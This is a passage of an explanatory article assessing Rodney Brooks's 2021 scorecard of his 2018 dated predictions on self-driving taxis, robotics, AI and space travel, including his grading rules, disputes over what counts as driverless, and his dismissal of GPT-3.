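# Rodney Brooks's 2021 scorecard of his 2018 predictions on self-driving cars, robotics and AI

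## The 2018 predictions and the rules for grading them

On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and artificial intelligence (AI), and space travel. He promised to grade them on his blog every New Year's Day until 2050. The third grading, *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* (Brooks, 2021), covers 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Brooks found that nearly all his predictions were holding up, and he refused to accept the pandemic as an excuse for other forecasters' failed predictions.

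Brooks has spent his career in AI and robotics. He joined the faculty of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1984, directed its AI Lab from 1997 to 2003, and then was founding director of its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). He also co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner; Rethink Robotics; and Robust.AI, whose mobile robots work in warehouses and factories.

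Brooks made the predictions because he was irritated by hype. In 2017 the press and the public were talking as if truck driving would soon disappear as a job, driverless cars would soon fill the roads and make them safe, and humanity would soon have a refuge on Mars. In the original post, Brooks complained that pundits could make wild claims because nobody held them, himself included, responsible for being right or wrong. So he attached years to his own claims. He chose a span of 32 years because he would be 95 when it ended and, he supposed, too tired to keep arguing.

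### From the laboratory to mass use

In his 2018 post, Brooks sorted technologies by how much of each one already existed. He counted electric cars and reusable rockets as easy because most of the problems had known solutions, though he granted that both took courage and invention. Manufacturers had more than a century of practice with brakes, seats, steering and windscreen wipers, so the builder of an electric car could reuse most of the existing design. Reusable rockets also drew on older technology. Germany built 5,200 liquid-fuelled V-2s in two years during the Second World War, engineers were landing test craft on jet thrust in the 1950s, and missiles have steered with grid fins since the 1970s.

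Brooks used Hyperloop, a scheme for shooting passenger capsules through sealed tubes at hundreds of miles an hour, as his example of a hard technology. Nobody had listed all the problems it raised, or shown how to keep passengers alive in a sealed capsule for the whole journey, let one capsule pass a station where another had stopped, or deal with a capsule stuck a hundred miles from the nearest exit.

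Brooks drew a rough scale from such cases. If no laboratory has demonstrated a thing, it is a long, long way off, even if the physics allows it. If only prototypes exist, it is still a long way off. If versions of it are already in use at scale and the remaining work is evolutionary, it may come fairly soon, but even then people may not want it. In 1996, engineers defined IPv6 to replace an internet addressing system that was running out of addresses. It faced no technical obstacles, but by the end of 2017 it carried between 2% and 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admitted that, by his own rules of thumb, he would have expected it to be universal by about 2010.

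The scale puts technologies in order but does not give dates. Brooks relies on his feel for the field to turn "a long way off" into a particular year, and the IPv6 example shows that this feel can be too optimistic by most of a decade. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, his essay of August 2026, allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, twenty or more for software to spread, longer for hardware, and over fifty years of mass use before a technology reshapes an economy. Hype moves much faster than any of these, and he argues that forecasters go wrong when they assume the rest will move as fast. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had made that mistake about every earlier technology too. His method therefore depends heavily on the past being a good guide to the pace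 of change.

### The dates and the colours

The predictions fill three tables: 18 rows on cars (including flying and electric ones), 14 on robotics and AI, and 11 on space travel, with Hyperloop placed among the rockets. Each row describes an event and gives it one or more of three labels:

- NET ("no earlier than") and a year: the event will not happen before that year.
- BY and a year: the event will have happened by that year.
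- NIML ("not in my lifetime"): the event will not happen before 2050.

A row with both a NET and a BY date sets a window. For instance, Brooks expected a US rocket to carry people into orbit again no earlier than 2019 and by 2021.

In 33 of the 43 rows, Brooks gives only NET dates or NIML, so he predicts only a minimum wait. Nine rows include a BY date, which commits him to something happening by then. The remaining row, on conversational agents, gives a NET date for a laboratory demonstration and "2025", with no label, for deployed systems.

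In his first review Brooks (2019) added a colour code for dates that had come due. Applied to the year 2021, it works like this:

| Label | What happens | Grade | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2021 | The event happens in 2020 or earlier | Too pessimistic | Red ("Tomato") |
| NET 2021 | The event has not happened by 1 January 2021 | Correct | Green |
| NET 2021 | The event is still absent years later | May change from correct to too optimistic | Light blue |
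| BY 2021 | The event happens by the end of 2021 | Correct | Green |
| BY 2021 | The event has not happened by the end of 2021 | Too optimistic | Darker blue |

One of Brooks's NET predictions has received two different grades. He gave NET 2021 to the first lane on a public freeway reserved for cars in driverless mode. If a highway agency had opened one in 2020, he would have had to colour the date red. None did, and on 1 January 2021 he called himself "technically correct", but noted that no one seemed to be working on the idea. A year later, in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) changed the grade to too optimistic. He had expected such lanes to be the safe way of getting autonomous cars onto freeways, but the industry had taken a different approach. He also questioned whether he deserved credit for predicting that something nobody had been trying to do wouldn't happen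 for a while.

The same doubt applies to every NET date. Such a prediction comes out correct if the technology is as hard as Brooks thought, but also if investors lose interest or a government changes its mind. He also didn't fix how many years must pass without the event before a prediction changes from green to blue. He wrote only that he "may" make the change, and for the freeway lane he waited one year. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), the mid-year post that retired the long tables, shows most clearly that a NET date can count as correct even when Brooks was too optimistic. He wrote of his forecast that no major city would clear human drivers out of a large district before 2027: "I was overly optimistic and so my prediction of NET 2027 is safe." He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic as well, and he expects to mark them "not wrong"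 in 2032 and 2036.

### What Brooks added in January 2021

Brooks called the 2021 scorecard a boring update. He copied the three tables from the year before and added eight dated comments. Two are about cars. One discusses the freeway lane, and in the other he still refused to accept that any company was running a driverless taxi service. Three are about AI, including the only one in which he admitted an error, in a prediction about venture capitalists.

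The other three predictions concern space and are the most straightforward to grade. SpaceX launched astronauts into orbit on 30 May 2020, two years later than the company had predicted but within Brooks's window. No private company flew people on a suborbital flight in 2020. Brooks had also predicted that a few handfuls of paying customers would take such flights no earlier than 2020, and he now wondered whether even 2021 was too soon. Four suborbital flights carried tourists in 2021, and Brooks later described the year as an apparent breakthrough for space tourism.

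Brooks concluded that only the venture capital prediction had proved too pessimistic, and he attributed that one to being hot-headed. He worried more that he had been too optimistic and had "bought into the hype too much". He had voiced the same concern a year earlier in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020), where he also mentioned one prediction that he feared was too pessimistic but declined to name it.

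The explanation of the colours in the 2021 post gives the wrong tally because Brooks carried it over from 2020 without updating it. It still lists no date as too pessimistic, although he admits a few paragraphs earlier that there was one. In the 2022 scorecard, he confirms that he had coloured one date red the year before. The explanation also counts five correct predictions, "with no new ones in January 2020", although Brooks claims success in the new comments for the SpaceX launch, the freeway lane and a prediction about press coverage of AI. These errors change no verdict, but the comments are a better guide to the 2021 grades than the explanation above them.

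### Brooks as his own judge

Forecasters tend to grade their own predictions generously. The best-documented case is Ray Kurzweil, a futurist known for predicting accelerating progress, who credited himself with 102 correct predictions out of 108 on one count and 127 out of 147 on another. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), volunteers rated 172 predictions from one of his books on a five-point scale. In one group, 42% of the ratings were true or weakly true, and in a second group, 30% were. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions as showing 86% accuracy, but the programmer Dan Luu went through the same list and got 7%. The outside graders also disagree widely with one another, so part of the gap between their grades and Kurzweil's comes from vague wording and differing standards.

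Most of Brooks's predictions leave less room for interpretation than Kurzweil's, because they name an event that either happens or does not. But some are as vague as any of Kurzweil's. Brooks conceded in 2018 that there would be no way to know exactly when venture capitalists had changed their minds, but he later graded himself on it. Definitions also give him latitude. In *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a thread calvinfo opened on the forum Hacker News, one reader accused him of "rules lawyering" over his forecast that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around a cluttered American home. Brooks had excluded small four-legged robots because, he said, they are unsafe near children and can only scramble, but neither condition appears in the 2018 wording. Another reader defended him, arguing that such robots charge through clutter rather than navigate around it. Both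 readings are defensible, so it matters that Brooks grades his own forecast. In January 2025 he added another grade, "hemming and hawing", for events that look like the predicted one but fall short of what companies had promised.

Brooks also gives no probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the events to which he assigns a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Brooks's predictions can't be checked this way, because NET 2027 could express near-certainty or a slight lean. The colours also don't show whether he was more confident about the dates he got right than about the ones he got wrong. In the 2018 post, Brooks did estimate that AI was less than 1% of the way to human-level ability, but he immediately added that he had made the figure up.

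Brooks also chose which questions to answer. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) recalls that he nearly added a date for the fall of Bitcoin to $200, but sensibly dropped it because he knew nothing about the pricing of cryptocurrencies. His record therefore covers forecasts he felt sure enough to publish, in fields he follows closely. The biggest surprise he reports from the first eight years, the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 from 46 launches to 582, did not affect his score because he had made no prediction about it. Many of his predictions were also responses to promises that executives had already made. For example, SpaceX was talking of cargo on Mars by 2022, and Brooks predicted no earlier than 2026. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan a score of 100% for doing much the same thing, taking the cautious side against other people's bad predictions. A high score of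 that kind is good evidence that the promises were wrong, but weaker evidence that Brooks can tell when a technology will arrive.

In a Los Angeles Times column, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, Hiltzik (2024) concluded that the predictions had "held up very well", but he was working from Brooks's own scorecard, so his verdict is not an independent assessment.

In his favor, Brooks has done several things that most forecasters avoid. Luu found that forecasters with good records knew their subject deeply and learned from their past errors, while those with poor records rarely reviewed their predictions. Brooks reviews his every year, and he downgraded the freeway lane prediction when he could have left it green. He dates his comments, so readers can see what he believed and when. He has also left the 2018 post unchanged, typing errors included, so others can grade him. The original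 is worth consulting because his later copies differ from it in at least one entry. Brooks wrote in 2026 that he had never altered the first three columns of the tables, but the first driverless taxi service, NET 2022 in the 2018 post, has been listed as NET 2021 in his copies since January 2022.

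## The self-driving predictions, and what counts as driverless

In 2018, Brooks expected cities to first make room for driverless cars, with special lanes, marked pick-up points and districts closed to human drivers, rather than have them replace ordinary cars one for one. Two of his predictions came due around the time of the 2021 scorecard. One was a freeway lane for driverless cars, which nobody built. The other was a driverless taxi service in a major US city, and its grade depends on what "driverless" means.

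### The freeway lane

Brooks imagined something like today's carpool lanes, and bet on the leftmost lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. People would keep their hands on the wheel until they had entered the lane. In 2022 he regraded this NET 2021 prediction as too optimistic because no one was working on such lanes. By then the left lanes of 101 were being rebuilt, but to create a toll lane with no special help for autonomous cars.

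Brooks blamed the industry's hubris, and his own in assuming that others would see the problem as he did. In 1997, the National Automated Highway System Consortium was working on roads that would help cars drive themselves. He wrote that such projects disappeared once companies promised cars that needed no outside help. He had also predicted a lane where cars would communicate and drive closer together (no earlier than 2024) and a profitable garage where cars would park themselves (no earlier than 2023). He saw no real progress on either.

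Brooks (2025) still thinks the industry was wrong to put sensors in cars rather than in roads. Roman roads, railways and the highways of Ford's era were all shared infrastructure, and he argues that sensors built into freeways could likewise have served every passing car, at a fraction of the cost of equipping each one. He gives no cost figures, and nobody has tested the idea by building such a freeway at scale.

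Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025, including on stretches of 101, without a reserved lane. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that a year later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways. Several cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time in 2026. These incidents lend some support to Brooks's view that cars needed a safer way onto freeways, although a reserved lane would also have roadworks and police in it.

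### Chandler, San Francisco and China

Brooks's main taxi prediction was that the first driverless "taxi" service in a major US city would start no earlier than 2022. He expected it to have pick-up points marked like bus stops, and limits on weather and time of day. In October 2020 the technology press reported that such a service had started, which, if true, would mean he had been too pessimistic.

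Waymo ran the service in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. It had been running cars there with no one in the driver's seat since 2019, and it now opened the service to the public. Brooks had refused to count it a year earlier because Chandler was only the 84th largest city in the US, the riders were pre-approved and barred from talking about anything that went wrong, and the cars did not run in the rain, when people most want taxis. He also objected that a remote human safety driver watched every ride.

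Opening the service to the public resolved only some of these objections. In the 2021 scorecard, Brooks quoted a news story about a "fully driverless taxi" that mentioned a few sentences later that the cars still had remote overseers. Waymo would not say directly that each overseer handled more than one car. Brooks took this to mean that the company might need a full-time person for every taxi, in which case removing the driver had saved it nothing. He added that Waymo was aiming for only 100 rides a week by the end of 2020.

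Brooks's figures seem inconsistent. A year earlier he had written, citing another news story, that one person could monitor several vehicles, so Waymo's refusal to give a number is weak evidence that the ratio was one to one. He had also put the total by the end of 2019 at about 100,000 rides, which would take 19 years at 100 a week. That total probably includes rides with a safety driver on board, which would make the two figures compatible, but Brooks does not explain the difference.

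He also claimed that demonstration services like these would lose money even at a thousand times the normal fare. At 100 rides a week and, say, $15 a ride, multiplying the fare by a thousand would bring in about $78 million a year. Brooks later estimated that Waymo had spent well over $10 billion in 15 years, or more than $650 million a year on average. His claim therefore holds if development costs are included, but it may not if only the cost of running the cars in Chandler is counted.

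Brooks had an easier case against Cruise, then the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors. According to a December 2020 headline, Cruise was testing "fully driverless cars" in San Francisco. Each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it at any time, and a second employee monitored it remotely. Cruise ran the tests on selected streets in the Sunset district, a quiet residential area with stop signs at every intersection. Brooks pointed out that a car can always stop abruptly there without causing trouble, which is not true of most city driving.

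The Chinese company AutoX said that it had removed both in-car and remote drivers and was running a driverless taxi service in several cities. This came closer to what Brooks was asking for, but only AutoX employees could use the service, for demonstrations. Brooks could not tell from the articles he read whether someone was still monitoring the cars remotely. The one video he had seen showed an empty car on empty roads, and he remarked that he had never seen an empty road in a Chinese city. He had no proof that AutoX's claim was false, but the company had not given outsiders a way to check it.

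### What Brooks told reporters to ask

Brooks blamed reporters for repeating press releases, so he gave them nine questions to put to any company that says it is testing driverless cars. The first two are whether an employee in the car can stop it or take over, and whether a remote person can do so, even if only by telling the car to stop or setting a point for it to drive to. The third is how many cars that person watches today, rather than how many the company hopes for in future. The next is about chase vehicles. As Brooks understood it, Cruise had people driving behind its cars to prevent rear-end collisions, which means paying for a second car and a driver.

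The other questions are whether the service runs at all hours and in bad weather, which streets it avoids, and whether passengers can get out three meters further on, change their destination, end the ride early or talk to the car itself.

These are good questions because a company can answer most of them with a number or a yes or no, and readers could then apply their own definition of driverless. A year later Brooks noticed that better-informed reporters had begun asking similar questions, though he did not know whether they had read his blog.

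### Does remote help disqualify a car?

Brooks's own definition of "self-driving" has changed, though he complains that companies have changed the term's meaning. His 2018 prediction does not mention remote staff. In January 2019, he ruled out any human "operating it remotely", and by 2021 he was also ruling out people who only oversee the cars. He had not published a definition of a driverless taxi as careful as his definition of a flying car. In his 2018 post, he required a flying car to be able to go anywhere a car can, and to take someone with a few hours' training on a 100-mile journey, much of it in the air. When companies began to call large multi-rotor helicopters flying cars, he could reject them by that definition.

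Brooks's 2018 wording is looser than his later standard in that it allows for limits on area, weather and time of day. When he complained in 2021 that companies were hiding such limits, this was a fair criticism of their publicity, but the limits were compatible with his prediction. The 2018 wording is also stricter in that he wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses", not demonstrations, and that the true test would come when the owners of driverless taxis were making money. The taxi service in Chandler was not in a major city and was not a viable business, so Brooks could have refused to count it without mentioning the remote overseers.

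Remote staff matter more for the later services in San Francisco. In 2025, Brooks explained that they give advice that overrides part of the car's planning, such as telling it to change lanes and go around a truck that will not move, but they do not steer, brake or accelerate. He later described three groups of people who support a Waymo on the road: agents whom passengers can call, staff who send commands to the car, and gig workers who go out to fix problems such as a door left open. By contrast, he said, the warehouse robots of his company, Robust.AI, have no remote operators, but anyone nearby can grab one and redirect it.

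Brooks quotes Waymo's statement about a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but a car would sometimes request a "confirmation check" from a human first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and they requested so many checks that a backlog built up and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo said that it had set up the checks out of caution in its early days and was now changing the software so that cars could act more decisively. The episode supports Brooks's point that the service still depended on having enough people to answer the cars' requests, even though the cars could handle most dark signals.

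The engineering body SAE International is less strict than Brooks about remote help. Its standard J3016 defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, and a revision published a few months after the 2021 scorecard distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time, whereas a remote assistant gives information or advice, such as a new path around an obstacle, while the car keeps driving itself. A car that gets such assistance can still be level 4, meaning it drives without a human ready to take over, within set limits of place and conditions. Brooks wrote in 2026 that a car which calls on remote humans is "somewhat less" than level 4.

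Brooks's argument from cost is better. The economic case for driverless taxis was that they would save the driver's wages, and every remote employee reduces that saving. He thinks the rate of human intervention will determine whether the business can make a profit.

Brooks's estimates of how often humans intervene are rough. He wrote in January 2025 that, by reports, it happened every one to two miles, and a year later that it was "believed to be every few miles". California's regulator now publishes a figure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 161,824 stops at which Waymo's remote team helped a car in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles. The gap between this and Brooks's estimates is very large, though it does not prove him wrong, because the figure may leave out advice that a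 car receives without stopping. The stops average about 1,760 a day across the state. If each took ten minutes, fewer than 40 eight-hour shifts would cover them, and Waymo's fleet is in the thousands. Standby staff and brief checks would add to that number, but even several times as many people would be far fewer than the one per car that Brooks suspected in Chandler.

Waymo has not yet clearly passed Brooks's business test. The Alphabet division that includes it had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $2.05 billion, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division has other businesses, so these figures do not show Waymo's own loss. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their California miles that quarter without a passenger. Under the 2018 wording, someone could therefore still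 argue that no driverless taxi service has arrived, even leaving aside remote assistance.

### The later grades

On 1 January 2022, Brooks marked the main taxi prediction correct. He wrote that nothing had happened "in any meaningful way", even in Chandler, where rescue vehicles still sometimes brought a human driver to take over. The date in his tables changed that year from "no earlier than 2022" to "no earlier than 2021", but he would have been right with either. He also wrote that he now expected the prediction to prove wildly optimistic.

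In 2023, Cruise and Waymo were both carrying passengers in San Francisco with no one at the wheel. Brooks did not count either service as driverless, because Cruise had admitted that humans intervened a few percent of the time, and he assumed the same of Waymo unless it clearly said otherwise. Cruise suspended operations in late 2023, after another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. General Motors closed the business in December 2024.

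The dispute over definitions most affects another of Brooks's predictions. He had predicted that a driverless taxi service that picks people up and drops them off anywhere within its area, as Uber does, would arrive no earlier than 2032. In January 2025, he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He withheld full credit because humans were in the loop and because Waymo was less flexible than a human driver about where it stopped. It sometimes left him half a block from his house in the rain, though it could always have pulled in at his door.

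The prediction asks for arbitrary locations, so his complaint about drop-offs follows from its wording, but his complaint about remote humans does not. He printed the date twice in that row of his January 2025 and January 2026 scorecards, and his mid-2026 count of open predictions seems to leave this prediction out. He apparently regards it as graded, with the "hemming and hawing" label that he introduced that year.

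The table below shows how much depends on the definition. It sets aside the question of profit.

| Prediction | Date | If remote assistance is allowed | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First taxi service in a major city, with restrictions | NET 2022 | Correct, and close to the actual date | Correct, but increasingly too optimistic |
| Service in 10 major cities | NET 2025 | Correct | Correct |
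| Service in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | NET 2028 | Very likely correct | Almost certainly correct |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in the area | NET 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years, unless Waymo's choice of stopping places rules it out | Still open |

The strict definition makes Brooks's first taxi date look worse, because the event still hasn't happened years later, whereas by the ordinary meaning of "driverless" he was only a year or two early. But it also keeps another prediction from counting as his clearest error about cars. He thought a taxi able to stop anywhere would come a decade after one restricted to marked stops, but Waymo never needed the marked stops.

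### Fifty cities

In mid-2026, Brooks loosened his definition for the 50-city prediction. He wrote that he had meant truly driverless taxis, but the world had "changed out from under me", so he would also count services in which a remote human can intervene. He still excluded any with a safety driver in a front seat. The looser definition made this NET prediction easier to prove wrong. He then graded it correct 18 months early, because Waymo had been in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he could not see it growing fivefold in 2027.

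Waymo has grown faster than Brooks expected. By 30 October 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities and listed 15 more as "up next", according to Hong. Nusca cites Waymo's own count of more than half a million rides a week, about 5,000 times the target that Brooks mocked in 2021. Most of these rides are in California, which had roughly 357,000 a week in September, the latest month in the regulator's data.

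To prove Brooks wrong, Waymo would now have to more than triple its number of cities, to 50, by the end of 2027, instead of multiplying it by five. It may have enough cars. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants to go from 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by then. That would be 400 for each of the 50 cities, about as many as Phoenix had in August 2025. Opening the cities is harder. Waymo started service in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa earlier in 2026 but did not let everyone there hail a ride until 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026). Opening all 15 cities on its list would still leave it 20 short of 50.

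## The AI and robotics predictions, and his dismissal of GPT-3

The AI grades depend on wording as much as the taxi grades do, because several of the 2018 predictions concern what journalists, investors and researchers would think about deep learning. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a function that squeezes it into a fixed range. In training, a program compares the network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers, changing the weights to reduce the error. The method became dominant in much of AI after 2012, when a deep network outperformed competing systems by a wide margin on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs.

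In January 2021 Brooks commented on three of the 14 predictions in his robotics and AI table. He graded two, about the press and about venture capitalists, and left the third, about the "next big thing" in AI, open. He also assessed two new systems outside the table, GPT-3 and AlphaFold, and his assessment of GPT-3 was probably the worst mistake in the post.

### The press and the investors

Brooks had predicted that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories "that the era of Deep Learning is over". He counted this as met, citing an Economist article headlined "An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in". According to the subheading, many people felt AI had failed to deliver after years of hype.

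That falls short of the prediction. A method can have limits, and disappoint people, without its era being over. Brooks separately predicted, in an earlier row of his table, that the technical press would be reporting on the limits of deep learning by 2018. He had also applied a stricter standard a year before, when he noted that outside contributors were already writing such opinion pieces but that reporters had not yet said it themselves. "Starts having stories" requires only a few examples, so he may well have been right, but he cited none that fits. The grade also covers only what newspapers printed. Deep learning itself was nowhere near finished, and the large language models (LLMs) that followed are deep networks.

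The other graded prediction was that venture capitalists would learn, no earlier than 2021, that an investment needs more than "X + Deep Learning" to pay off, where X is any business to which a start-up wants to add a neural network. In 2021 Brooks wrote that many investors had already seen through the hype and were concentrating on fundamentals, so he had been too pessimistic. He gave no figures or investors' names to support this.

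His later posts undercut this concession. A year afterwards he complained about the "massive funding" of Wayve and Waabi, two start-ups that wanted to automate driving almost entirely through machine learning. In January 2025 he wrote that hype was leading venture investors to fund anything that promised "impossibly large payoffs", and in January 2026 he doubted that the next decade's results would repay the investment going into AI and robotics. OpenAI, the company behind GPT-3 and ChatGPT, had announced a $40 billion funding round in March 2025.

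Large investments do not prove that investors are naive. OpenAI has paying customers, and backing it is a different bet from backing a start-up that adds a neural network to an existing trade. But judging by Brooks's own complaints, venture capitalists had not learned the lesson by the end of 2020. If so, his cynical 2018 forecast of "no earlier than 2021" was correct, and the one error he admitted in the 2021 scorecard was not an error.

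### The ouija board

Brooks wrote that AI had reached no big milestones in 2020. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, could once explain its main ideas to non-specialists in a one-hour lecture. Brooks saw nothing comparable in the year's research, which he described as all "down in the weeds". He expected that in thirty years nobody would remember 2020 for its advances in AI.

OpenAI had released GPT-3 in the middle of that year. GPT-3 is an LLM, a network that learns from a very large amount of text (about 100 billion words, by Brooks's figure) to predict what comes next. It writes by picking a likely next word or word fragment, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. It uses the transformer design, which Google researchers introduced in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer takes in a whole sequence and performs a calculation called attention, which determines,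 for each item, how much weight to give each of the others.

Brooks borrowed Will Bridewell's comparison of GPT-3 to a ouija board, because people see in it what they wish to see. He complained that The Guardian had published an essay as GPT-3's work after its editors cut eight blocks of about 500 words each down to some 1,100 words in total. He thought reporters were repeating the mistake people had made in the 1960s with Eliza, a simple chat program that users credited with understanding. He also objected that GPT-3 had only words and the relationships between them, "with no model of the world". A skeptical user could easily find prompts that exposed this, and he pointed to examples published by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. GPT-3's output was also sometimes racist or sexist because of the text it had learned from. He concluded that its "random rants" would keep it out of "any serious product".

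He added that GPT-n had really been invented in 1956. In the preface to *Automata Studies*, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy described a machine that appears to think by looking up a stored response to every possible input. Brooks wrote that a trained GPT-3 was "just like" this machine, except that nobody in 1956 knew how to train it.

The comparison is weak. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible 20-word prompts, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, cannot store an answer for each one, so it has to produce answers to new prompts, which a dictionary can't do. In January 2025, Brooks still described LLMs as essentially looking things up in their weights, but he added that they perhaps merge similar questions and then merge the answers, which the 1956 machine did not do.

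A reader called the 1956 claim absurd because training deep networks is the hard part. The reader also asked about transformers improving as they grow, and about GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic and solve Winograd schemas (sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to) without being trained specifically for either. Brooks did not answer the point about scaling. He said that people excited about GPT-3 were mistaking particular performances for general capabilities. He thought neither GPT-3 nor the transformer would have a "significant or sustained long term impact", and expected them to be grouped with Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge, and with the IBM machines Deep Blue and Watson. He placed backpropagation and deep learning in a pantheon that he thought transformers would never join.

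Another reader doubted that people would forget transformers so easily. Brooks thanked this reader warmly and invited readers to hold him to his view, noting that he had 29 years to repent.

It took much less time than that. GitHub released Copilot, a programming assistant that ran on a descendant of GPT-3, in June 2021. ChatGPT, which ran on a later descendant, followed in November 2022. As of late 2026, a large share of the world's office workers and programmers routinely use chatbots and coding agents based on transformers.

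Brooks was right that a model trained to produce likely text will sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, but wrong to assume that this would rule out serious products. In his January 2026 scorecard, he says that the first time he used ChatGPT, for help moving a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, it gave him detailed instructions for library calls that did not exist. He also describes lawyers who filed briefs citing made-up precedents. Companies nevertheless found uses in which people or other software could check the output, and Brooks praises the "real progress" of coding assistants in the same scorecard.

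### AlphaFold

The reader who defended transformers also cited AlphaFold, a system from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. A protein's shape largely determines how it interacts with other molecules, including drugs. Brooks called AlphaFold "a real push forward" but denied that it had solved the problem. He wrote that it did very well on some proteins and very badly on others, and that nobody could tell which predictions were good without already knowing the correct shapes. He thought it might never revolutionize drug discovery, and that it did not advance AI or machine learning "at all".

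The reader replied that the analysis Brooks linked to was more favorable than he made it sound. Its author considered AlphaFold 2 a general solution to predicting protein structures, though not a universal one, and distinguished this from explaining how proteins fold. Brooks was also wrong that users have no warning of bad predictions. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and low scores are a useful but imperfect guide to where the prediction is likely to be wrong.

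Biologists have since adopted AlphaFold widely. DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute released more than 200 million predicted structures in 2022, and two of AlphaFold's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Neither fact resolves Brooks's doubt about drug discovery. His claim that AlphaFold did nothing for AI is also defensible if AI means the study of intelligence. The reader agreed with him on this point, reasoning that people are hopeless at predicting protein structures, so a program that does it well reveals little about how they think.

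### The next big thing

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He said that someone was already working on it and that papers about it were already in print. He also predicted that many earlier candidates would be given the title and that none would live up to it.

In January 2021 Brooks saw no real candidate, but thought one might come from work on abilities that current systems lacked, such as common sense and attention. By attention he meant focusing on the relevant part of a problem, not the calculation inside a transformer. He had watched his 18-month-old grandson try to open doors with four different unfamiliar locks. The boy tried all sorts of forces and grips on the lock but ignored the wood, except when he pulled on the door to see whether it had opened. Brooks estimated that this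 made the search a couple of orders of magnitude smaller than it would be for a program that tries to learn everything from scratch. He wanted researchers to build this kind of focus into their systems.

A year later Brooks included transformers in his list of candidates, but objected that everything on it derived from deep learning. If nothing else came along, he wrote, he would "probably have to give myself a bad grade on this prediction". In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, published weeks after ChatGPT launched, Brooks (2023) favored neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with older methods based on explicit symbols. He allowed that LLMs "may find a niche". By January 2024 he was claiming that his prediction had come true. He said that the next big thing was LLMs, that it had arrived in 2023, and that the key paper dated from 2017. He repeated the claim in 2026 and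 admitted each time that he had been lucky with the date.

The timing was good, and so was the idea that the key paper already existed. But LLMs are a form of deep learning, so by the standard Brooks set in January 2022 he should have given himself a bad grade, unless "beyond" is read as "after". His remark about earlier claims also looks wrong, because enthusiasts were already making large claims for GPT-3 in 2020, and those are the claims that proved correct. The prediction is also less daring than it appears, because Brooks believes that AI always has a next big thing and counts neural networks as having been it three times before. He was mainly predicting when the next one would arrive.

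Brooks had promised to swallow his pride and say so if GPT-3 or transformers turned out "to be worth anything". The AI sections of his scorecards from 2023 to 2026 contain no such admission. In January 2026 he asked himself whether he had seen LLMs coming and answered "No and yes", explaining that in 2018 he had no idea what the next big thing would be. That explanation omits that he had examined the technology in 2021 and ruled it out, which is more embarrassing than failing to foresee it in 2018.

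His opinion later softened. In *What Will Transformers Transform?* (March 2023), he expected "valuable tools" as well as damage. In January 2025 he called it a surprise that LLMs work as well as they do, and wrote that they seem to infer some representation that does not depend on any particular human language. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that GPT-3 had nothing but words and their relationships.

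Brooks could still argue that five years is too short to judge "sustained long term impact". In January 2024 he warned that another AI winter, a collapse of interest and funding, might be near, and Hiltzik quoted the warning in his column. Two years later Brooks wrote that AI was at "peak popular hype". He now expects researchers to try many replacements for today's artificial neurons, network structures and training methods. But he doubts that a clear winner will emerge by 2036, and thinks that displacing the current approaches will take much longer. If he is right, transformers will have lasted two decades or more and had the sustained impact he said they never would.

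### A conversational agent with a memory

Brooks's prediction about conversational agents came closer to describing the new systems. In 2018 he imagined an agent that "carries long term context" and does not easily fall into recognizable, repeated patterns. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025.

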